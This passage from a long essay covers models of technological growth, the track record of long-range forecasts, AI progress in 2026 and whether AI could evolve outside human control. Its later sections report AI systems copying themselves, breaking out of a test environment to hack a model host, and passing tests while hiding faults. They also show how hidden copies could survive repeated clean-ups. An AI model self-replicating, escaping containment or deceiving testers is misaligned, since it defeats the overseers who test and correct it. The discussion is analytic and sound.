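- μ is the share of items that disappear at each step, as horse-drawn carriages did after the car.
- C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i items from those that exist.
- α(i) is the share of these combinations that people actually make and find useful. It usually falls as i rises, because it is harder to combine many things than two.

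In the simplest case, nothing disappears and every combination works, so μ is 0 and every α(i) is 1. Two items can form one pair, which makes three items. Three items can form three pairs and one triple, so the total becomes 3 + 4 = 7. Seven items have 120 combinations of two or more, which brings the total to 127. In general, M items become 2ᴹ − 1. The next total is 2¹²⁷ − 1, or about 10³⁸, and the one after that has more than 10³⁷ digits.

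This version recounts some combinations at every step. When Cortês and colleagues removed the repeats, the sequence became 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷, so the correction hardly matters.

With more realistic settings, a long period of slow growth comes before the explosion. Its length depends heavily on the share of combinations that succeed and the number of starting items. With two starting items, the explosion comes after 85 steps if 1 in 100 combinations succeeds, and after 7,800 if 1 in 10,000 does. With ten starting items, it comes after 20 steps even if only 1 in 10,000 succeeds. With two starting items and a success rate of 1 in 100, losing 0.4% of items at each step delays the explosion to step 167, and losing 1% makes all the items disappear.

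Chance adds further uncertainty. Steel and colleagues studied a version in which items appear and vanish at random, and proved that it always ends in explosion or extinction. In one example where no items vanish, the explosion comes after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12. So even someone who knew the exact settings could not predict exactly when the explosion would come, and nobody knows the settings for human technology.

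### Growth that explodes without much warning

Many inventions improve on a single earlier one. A new kind of spinning top may fix a fault in the previous one, and dogs evolve through mutations and breeding with other dogs, not by merging with unrelated things. Cortês and colleagues therefore added a second process, in which new items arise from single items at a steady rate.

In their example, this rate is 1% per step, and only one combination in a million succeeds. The table shows the growth starting from two items.

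| Step | Items with both processes | Items with 1% growth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 180 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| 210 | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| About 220 | Over a million | 17.9 |

For 200 steps, growth is almost perfectly exponential. Near step 210, combinations supply about half of the new items, but the total is still only 6% above the simple exponential curve. Anyone whose counts were off by a few per cent could easily miss the difference. About ten steps later, the total has passed a million.

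Cortês and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict when such an explosion will happen until it has begun. They also suggest that, if the equation describes humanity's effect on the environment, it could imply human extinction within decades. The equation does not support that timescale, because its steps have no fixed length in years.

The example shows that a long record of steady growth is weak evidence that growth will stay steady. It is equally weak evidence that growth will explode, since the right-hand column matches the first 200 steps almost as well.

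### Why a good fit does not give a date

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of world population. It had the form

N = C / (T − t)

where N is the population, t is the year and C is a constant. The population doubles whenever the time left until year T halves, so it becomes infinite at T. They put this date, with some humour, at Friday 13 November 2026.

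The curve fitted past population figures very well. In 1960, 66 years before the predicted date, there were about 3 billion people. The curve implied 6 billion by 1993 and 12 billion by about 2010, but the real figures were about 5.6 and 7 billion. The date has now passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, explain why such dates are unreliable. A small change in the latest data can move the date a lot. If Charlemagne had fitted the curve to data up to the year 800, he would have expected it to reach infinity about 300 years later. Napoleon would have expected this in about 30 years. The infinite value also comes from treating time and the number of people as continuous. If growth happens in separate steps, the numbers may become enormous but stay finite.

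Above all, the curve leaves out anything that might slow growth. It matched the years before 1960 because those influences were still too weak to show. More data from the same period could have improved the fit without revealing that birth rates were about to fall.

Curves fitted to lists of milestones are also unreliable because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A list that includes one milestone from 8,000 years ago, one from 4,000, one from 2,000 and so on will always produce a curve that reaches infinity near the time the list was written, whenever that was. Bellina and colleagues cite curves that earlier researchers fitted to two such lists, which run from the early universe or early life to modern times, and those curves reach infinity in 2029 and 2027.

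### What could remove the explosion

The explosion in the equation depends on every item remaining available for new combinations. In practice, old technologies fall out of use. Solé and colleagues (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, added ageing, so that inventors are less likely to build on older inventions. Bellina and colleagues report that this prevents the explosion in some cases. To take an extreme example, if inventors combine only pairs from the latest 20 items, they always have 190 pairs to choose from, however many items came before.

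Inventors can also test only a limited number of combinations. If 1,000 inventors each test ten per year, they test 10,000 a year whether there are a million possible combinations or 10³⁸. If a constant share of these tests succeeds, the number of inventions rises by the same amount every year. Cortês and colleagues mention a limit of this kind but leave it for later work. The limit would be less restrictive if the number of inventors could grow quickly, for example because AI systems joined the search.

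The number of United States patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, much more slowly than the equation predicts if all earlier inventions stay available. This fits the idea that something holds growth back. Ageing is one possible explanation. Bellina and colleagues offer another, in which inventors combine categories of technology and the number of categories grows only linearly. Both explanations fit the past, but their predictions could differ if new categories began to appear faster.

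Whichever version of the equation is right, it predicts only how many items there will be, and a count of 127 could refer to spears, songs or vaccines. The equation also leaves out cooperation, except perhaps indirectly, if people who share ideas try more combinations.

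## How well people have predicted the distant future

Several equations can fit the history of technology equally well and still give different predictions about its future, so checking forecasts that people recorded in advance is a better test of foresight. Few of these forecasts extend more than a few years ahead, and many that do are too vague to check. The usable records suggest that people often foresee the direction of change and can sometimes pick the right outcomes from a list, but are much worse at predicting timing.

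### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast events up to 25 years ahead. The 1988 group had 13 people, including four experts on nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 experts on proliferation and nine on borders. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, from Pakistan to Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

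Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, graded the answers with the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

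The table compares the forecasters with two simple baselines. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every case the same probability, equal to how often such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Subject | Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear weapons | Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
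| Nuclear weapons | Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders | No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders | Actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders | Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts tied with the baselines at five years but clearly beat them at 10 and 25. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. On borders, both groups beat the baselines, but the experts had no advantage over the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise may have helped more with nuclear weapons because the engineering of a bomb rests on much clearer principles than the politics of borders.

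People had to say which countries would change and how soon, so these forecasts tested timing and, to some extent, content. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea in 2006. But the researchers had supplied the list of countries and the event to look for, so nobody had to foresee a new kind of thing, which is what Kauffman considers impossible.

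The evidence is also thin. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and the scores count Pakistan and North Korea twice because both groups judged them. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock calls the proliferation experts' success surprising, because specialists in world politics usually struggle to beat well-informed generalists.

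In 1997, the experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-experts put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, which could have ruined their reputation.

### Science-fiction writers and futurists

People who write about future technology usually have to identify the new thing themselves, which is a harder test of whether they can foresee what will happen. Arb Research, a small research firm, searched about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three leading science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century, and scored hundreds of their predictions. The firm concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

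Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study. The table shows the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, taken from Karnofsky (2022), *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The last column is a stricter calculation from the same counts.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous and near misses | Share right, counting them as wrong |
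|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky is most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs. Asimov also expected that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by then. But he wrongly predicted that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. He also thought the 2014 World's Fair would show ballet in a transparent cube, but there was no World's Fair that year.

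The stricter column counts both near misses and ambiguous predictions as wrong, which is fair for near misses but too harsh for ambiguous predictions. How we count these cases matters even more in small categories. Among Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do, 11 were right and four were wrong, so 73% were right. Another eight were ambiguous or near misses, and counting them as wrong lowers the figure to 48%.

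Vague wording can also raise a score. Arb marked one passage as clearly right even though it is only a question about whether computers would make sport less interesting, so it could not turn out false. Arb gave the same mark to a prediction that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent with time, which mostly extends an existing trend. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure, so he was almost bound to get one of them right.

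The difference between generous and strict grading is largest for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, but only 4 of the 59 predictions on the same list, or 7%, came true as written. By a similarly strict standard, the physicist Michio Kaku gets 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%.

Karnofsky cites two more generous checks of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were at least weakly true as at least weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky rates this record between "mediocre" and "fine", but even these figures make that rating hard to defend for the 2019 predictions.

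Many of these errors concern timing. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, he expected this by 2029, 18 years later than his earlier date. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Two robotic landers began working there in 1976, but both had stopped transmitting by 1983. Such forecasters may deserve some credit for the direction of change, but no outcome could prove them wrong if they can keep moving the date.

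A high score does not show much foresight if the predictions were easy. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected drastic change. His record shows good judgement, but it gives us little idea of what the future will contain.

A forecaster's score also depends on how confident they were. About 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's well-known book *The Year 2000* came true. On one reading that Karnofsky mentions, Kahn and Wiener were 90–95% confident in them. Someone who gives every forecast a 90% chance and is right 45% of the time has a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Giving each forecast a 45% chance would have scored just under 0.25. Karnofsky therefore separates the ability to make interesting predictions from knowing how likely they are to be right.

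Detailed knowledge seems to help, as it did with nuclear weapons. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft executives correctly predicted in internal memos that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was. But we remember these memos partly because they were right, so we can't use them to estimate how often well-informed people are wrong.

### Forecasts about AI

Karnofsky argues that forecasts about transformative AI should be more reliable than Asimov's, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, weighed counterarguments and stated their uncertainty as probabilities. This is plausible, but careful forecasters have also made large errors about AI.

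Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of their 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

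A summary by the institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
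| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four results an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. A forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad result gives a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. Forecasters had estimated the year in which AI would win gold, so their error was mainly in expecting it too late.

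Forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. We therefore can't correct long-range forecasts just by assuming that everything will happen sooner than people think.

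Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

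The institute now repeatedly surveys another panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's forecasts were mostly far more cautious than those of AI company leaders. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In the survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

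The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, so the overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Both groups are therefore fairly confident about the direction of change but very unsure about its timing.

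Since the previous summer, the superforecasters' average rating for AI in 2040 had also risen from 7.50 to 7.89 on a 1-to-10 scale of technological importance, and the experts' had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. One upward revision is weak evidence of a bias, but if the next several are also upward, the panel is probably reacting too slowly.

AI nearly reached the level given in one short-range forecast before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

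### Two surprises in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

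Someone who extended the earlier line in February 2026 would have been right that loss would keep falling, but far off on the timing. They would have expected a drop of about 0.017 over the next nine months. The new rate implies a drop of 0.117, which the old line would not have reached until more than four years later. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, suggested that progress would slow, so anyone who relied on them to predict the pace of improvement wrongly expected it to fall when it rose.

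The break may not be the start of a lasting acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the rapid fall is progress that would otherwise have come earlier, and the fall could soon slow.

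Loss is also only one measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A comment on the LessWrong page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* instead uses an index that combines many tests of ability. On this index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, while Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. A forecaster would therefore have needed to predict different turning points for different companies and measures.

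The second surprise came in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

A rule that extended the old trend would have predicted less than one such result in six months. Such rules had outperformed individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so a method with a good record can still fail badly when the pace changes.

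The median expert in the 2025 panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This supports the panel's view of the direction of progress, but a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year, so the forecast implied that success within the first year or so was unlikely.

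Mathematicians had written down the problems long before, but the panel did not need to foresee the content of any proof, so Popper's argument that nobody can know a future discovery in advance still applies. For the same reason, the surprise is weak evidence about whether people can foresee entirely new fields or technologies.

### Why no record covers centuries

The longest forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues could score covered 25 years. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on their results, calls this range "medium-term". A fair test over two centuries would need many precise forecasts from around 1826, with probabilities attached, and nobody has found such a collection.

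Old predictions are weak evidence of how well people can forecast the distant future. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?*, many are too vague to judge, while others concern things that governments or researchers no longer measure reliably. A few have clear dates, such as von Foerster's 1960 curve for world population, which failed after 66 years, but one failure is not enough to estimate how often such forecasts succeed.

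So far, there is little evidence that short-range accuracy helps us decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the early questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about risks to humanity by 2100. In Tetlock's 1997 group, the proliferation experts had a better short-range record than the non-experts, but their average estimate of the chance of nuclear war within a century was almost the same, at 40% compared with 42%.

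A short record is weak evidence about risk over centuries. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without one is 78%. If the risk is 0.2% a year, the chance is 95%. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war therefore favor the lower figure only slightly. Over 300 years, however, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 95% at the higher risk and 45% at the lower. Both 300-year figures assume that the annual risk stays the same for three centuries, which no 25-year record can show.

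Extending the forecasters' error rates does not solve the problem either. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and projected them forwards. After just over 50 years, forecasters would do no better on borders than someone who always says 50%. The proliferation experts would still do better than that after a century. If we draw the same type of curve through their rounded scores at 5 and 25 years, they would keep this advantage for about 600 years, but because of rounding alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 200 to more than 4,000 years. Many of the countries in the questions may not exist by then.

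Researchers can test a model on past centuries, as Turchin and colleagues did with the growth of states. This is useful, but they already knew how history had turned out when they chose which causes to examine. The next long-range results from Tetlock's study are due in 2047, when its 50-year forecasts of nuclear war can be checked.

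## Could AI systems form or join a new evolving unit?

Some evolutionary biologists ask whether AI could itself begin to evolve and whether this would continue the series of major transitions, while forecasters have mostly tried to predict what AI will be able to do. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, who drew up the original list of transitions, held that these events could easily not have happened and that there might be no more. Szathmáry now thinks that AI could bring about another.

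AI could do this as a rival or as a partner. As a rival, it would be a population of programs that copy themselves and compete with people for electricity, computers and other resources. As a partner, it would come to reproduce together with people, as mitochondria do with the cells around them. (Wright's global brain would also be a partnership, but it could exist without ever reproducing.)

A partnership would be a fusion only if its members reproduced together. Programs that escaped human control would start a new line of descent alongside ours without joining a larger whole. This would count as a major transition only under the wider definition Szathmáry defends, which includes new ways of passing on information.

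### What evolution by selection requires

The standard conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, are variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. None of these requires genes, so software can meet them.

A language model is easy to copy because it is largely a file of numbers. But copying alone does not lead to evolution. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses multiply without any source of mutation, so they don't improve, even though some spread faster than others.

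AI systems have more ways to vary. Developers can train a copy further, merge two models, or attach an adapter, a small file that changes how a model behaves. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also rewrite its own instructions and notes.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that language-model agents will meet all three conditions. Agents differ in their underlying models and instructions, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and users and companies favour those that do their tasks well. This is true, but cars meet the conditions in much the same way, since engineers copy successful designs and buyers choose between them. The dispute is therefore more about who decides what gets copied than about whether selection acts on AI.

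The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave an influential early version of the worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, competition between AI developers will satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and selection usually produces selfish creatures. Hendrycks thought the conditions that lead animals to help one another, such as kinship and returned favours, were unlikely to hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

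### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* with the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which success depends on an open environment and human control erodes.

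AI developers already work as breeders when they generate many versions of a program, test them and build on the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a changed version, and tests the result on programming tasks. An older program called Tierra is closer to an ecosystem. Its small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody set them a goal. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* lists parasites, and parasites of those parasites, among what evolved there, though Tierra ran in a sealed environment.

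AI could evolve much faster than organisms do because a copy of an AI system can inherit whatever the original learned. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, do not inherit the strong arms their parent built through work. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that AI could improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

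AI systems can also borrow whole modules from one another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to the way bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. A lineage that cannot borrow has to develop each skill itself. But if ten agents each develop one useful skill, a merged successor could in principle have all ten a generation later, provided the skills work together.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that AI could become dangerous without general intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. They also argue that any efficient self-copying system will eventually divert resources that people need. The rabies example shows that a simple thing can exploit a much cleverer one. But it is weak evidence of how soon AI could do the same, because viruses have had an enormous number of generations to adapt to their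 hosts.

Imperfect attempts at control could make things worse, just as overusing antibiotics has produced resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are running on other people's computers, and 1 in 10,000 carries a change that helps it hide. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the change, and the survivors multiply until there are a million again.

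| | Share of copies that can hide |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.01% |
| After one clean-up | 0.5% |
| After two | 20% |
| After three | 93% |

This happens only if hidden copies already exist and can multiply between clean-ups. A company that holds every copy of a model can delete them all.

### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. The more that intelligent agents direct which variants arise and which survive, the less reason there is to expect the results of blind selection. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals.

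Human Progress explains that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most roam and find their own mates. Dog breeders have selected against aggression towards people. AI companies similarly withdraw or retrain models that misbehave, so intense competition between companies need not produce aggressive AI.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection acts less strongly on AI because developers share improvements so freely that lines of descent mix. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see much the same fact as a reason to expect fast evolution. Bacteria support their view on this point, since they often exchange genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

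Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to comparing AI with domesticated animals. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people have been able to control other species because they have more of it.

Boudry answers that programmers have spent decades making chess computers stronger without making them any harder to control. This shows that skill at a task does not automatically bring a drive to escape. It is weaker evidence about systems that can write software and use the internet, because a chess program can only choose moves, and getting better at that gives it no new way to get out of control.

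Another objection is that AI has many breeders with different aims. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose files are public. A social media platform may select for systems that hold people's attention, and criminals may select for systems that get past security filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since thousands of people bred very different dogs without any central plan. He accepts that bad breeders can do harm, but attributes the harm to their intentions rather than to blind evolution.

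This distinction matters less if the system escapes. A program that criminals have bred to avoid detection would already have a useful ability when it escaped. But a reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs remain tamer than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI system might likewise keep much of its trained docility at first, though perhaps not for long if less docile copies spread faster.

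### Boudry's commentary and the answer to it

Boudry published a shorter version of his argument in July 2026 in PNAS, the journal in which *Evolvable AI* had appeared. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour without understanding what produces it, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

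In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes. AI differs in scale, however, because millions of people may be using copies of the same model, while one bad dog can do only limited damage. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

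They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, which could help it gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry replies that deception in nature helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas deceiving a user doesn't help a language model make more copies of itself. In his view, the model only imitates deceptive people in its training data.

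Boudry is right that most deceptive answers bring a model no such benefit. But developers decide which models to keep partly by testing them, so they are more likely to keep a model that hides a fault in testing than one that shows it. Boudry answers in his earlier essay that companies train against deceptive behaviour. This works only for the deception they notice, and it could favour the kinds they miss.

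To gauge how close the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. A reader's comment on Boudry's later essay describes a real incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such escapes show that containment can fail, but evolution would follow only if the escaped copies kept running, differed from one another and left further copies that inherited the differences.

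Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry distrusts this principle because it tends to leave out the harm of doing without a technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. But he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so both sides agree that AI reproducing outside human control would be dangerous. Boudry even thinks someone will probably release such a system eventually, by accident or on purpose.

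He doubts that this would be a catastrophe. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without either side winning. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because any species that a parasite did wipe out is no longer here to be counted. Parasites also need living hosts, while an AI system that could run its own power stations and data centres would not need people. No system can do that today, so for now an escaped AI would depend on the people it was exploiting.

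### Humans and AI as one individual

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider the possibility of partnership. In an article that Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) excerpts, they argue that people and AI could come to function as an "integrated evolutionary individual", with selection acting on the combination. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see:

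- AI systems influence whom people meet as partners, what jobs they get and what education they receive.
- People train AI, which then changes how people behave.
- People rely on AI to remember, decide and coordinate, and may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which people provide reproduction and energy, and AI is the centre for information. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reads them as suggesting that today's competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of a culture and its AI.

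Most accounts of fusion describe separate lineages that join, as a host cell and a bacterium did. But people made AI, so in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks whether a lineage can produce a new part from within and then begin to reproduce together with it. He calls this an autogenic transition.

Contagious cancers show that a body can produce a new lineage, though one that harms it. Experiments with microbes suggest that such a lineage can sometimes become useful. Mutant cells that exploited a simple group could also start new groups, so they came to act as its reproductive cells.

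Rainey describes three routes by which AI might become part of an evolving unit with people.

| Route | What happens | Do people and AI reproduce as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure | Developers keep updating AI, which changes the conditions in which people live and have children | No |
| Separate AI lineages | AI copies itself with inherited variation and becomes a partner to people | Possibly |
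| Inherited AI | Children reliably receive AI that derives from their parents' AI | Yes |

He places today's language models on the first route. They accumulate improvements as developers retrain them, but they persist without having offspring.

Rainey illustrated the third route in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) by imagining institutions that give every child an AI system copied from its parents' systems. Inheritance is essential here. Suppose half of all families use one kind of assistant and half use another, and families with the first kind raise 10% more children. If children always keep their parents' kind, the first kind's share rises to 52% after one generation and 72% after ten. If children choose at random, its share stays at 50%, however many more children those families raise.

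Ten human generations take roughly 250 to 300 years, while developers replace AI models within months or a few years. A parent's assistant would be out of date by the time a child grew up, so inheritance would have to involve something more lasting, such as the family's data. If nearly everyone used the same few models, there would also be little variation between families for selection to act on.

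Companies could change faster. They vary and compete, but they do not normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and training methods became part of an AI system that someone could copy to a new place. The copy could then recruit people and build a company like the first. Competition would favour the combinations of company and AI best at producing such descendants, and these companies would probably select and keep employees who followed the AI's routines.

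Rainey warns that people might not control a unit they formed with AI. When the eukaryotic cell formed, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the subordinate mitochondrion. Selection acting on the combined unit would not favour people just because they made the AI. But according to Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey is not predicting this outcome, only setting out how biologists could recognise it.

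Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that people and AI could form an evolutionary individual without forming a single mind, and that a single mind would require further kinds of organisation.

### Dependence without shared reproduction

Rainey and Hochberg mainly list signs of dependence, and people and AI systems already depend on each other. AI systems depend entirely on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Many people now rely on AI at work, though humanity could still live without it.

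Humans and AI systems do not reproduce together. People have children without AI, and companies train new models without regard to whose children will use them. A person who switches assistants stays in the same lineage, and a model's users do not disappear when its developer withdraws it.

Dependence can last for thousands of years without leading to shared reproduction. Modern maize can hardly spread its seeds without farmers, and hundreds of millions of people rely on it for food, but maize and people reproduce separately. Turney counted farming as a fusion. By the stricter standard that West and colleagues use for bodies and insect colonies, farming is only a close partnership, and the relationship between people and AI is looser than that.

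### Do populations of AI agents cooperate?

A larger unit could also form from AI systems alone. Its members would face the same free-rider problem as cells or citizens, and researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents can solve it.

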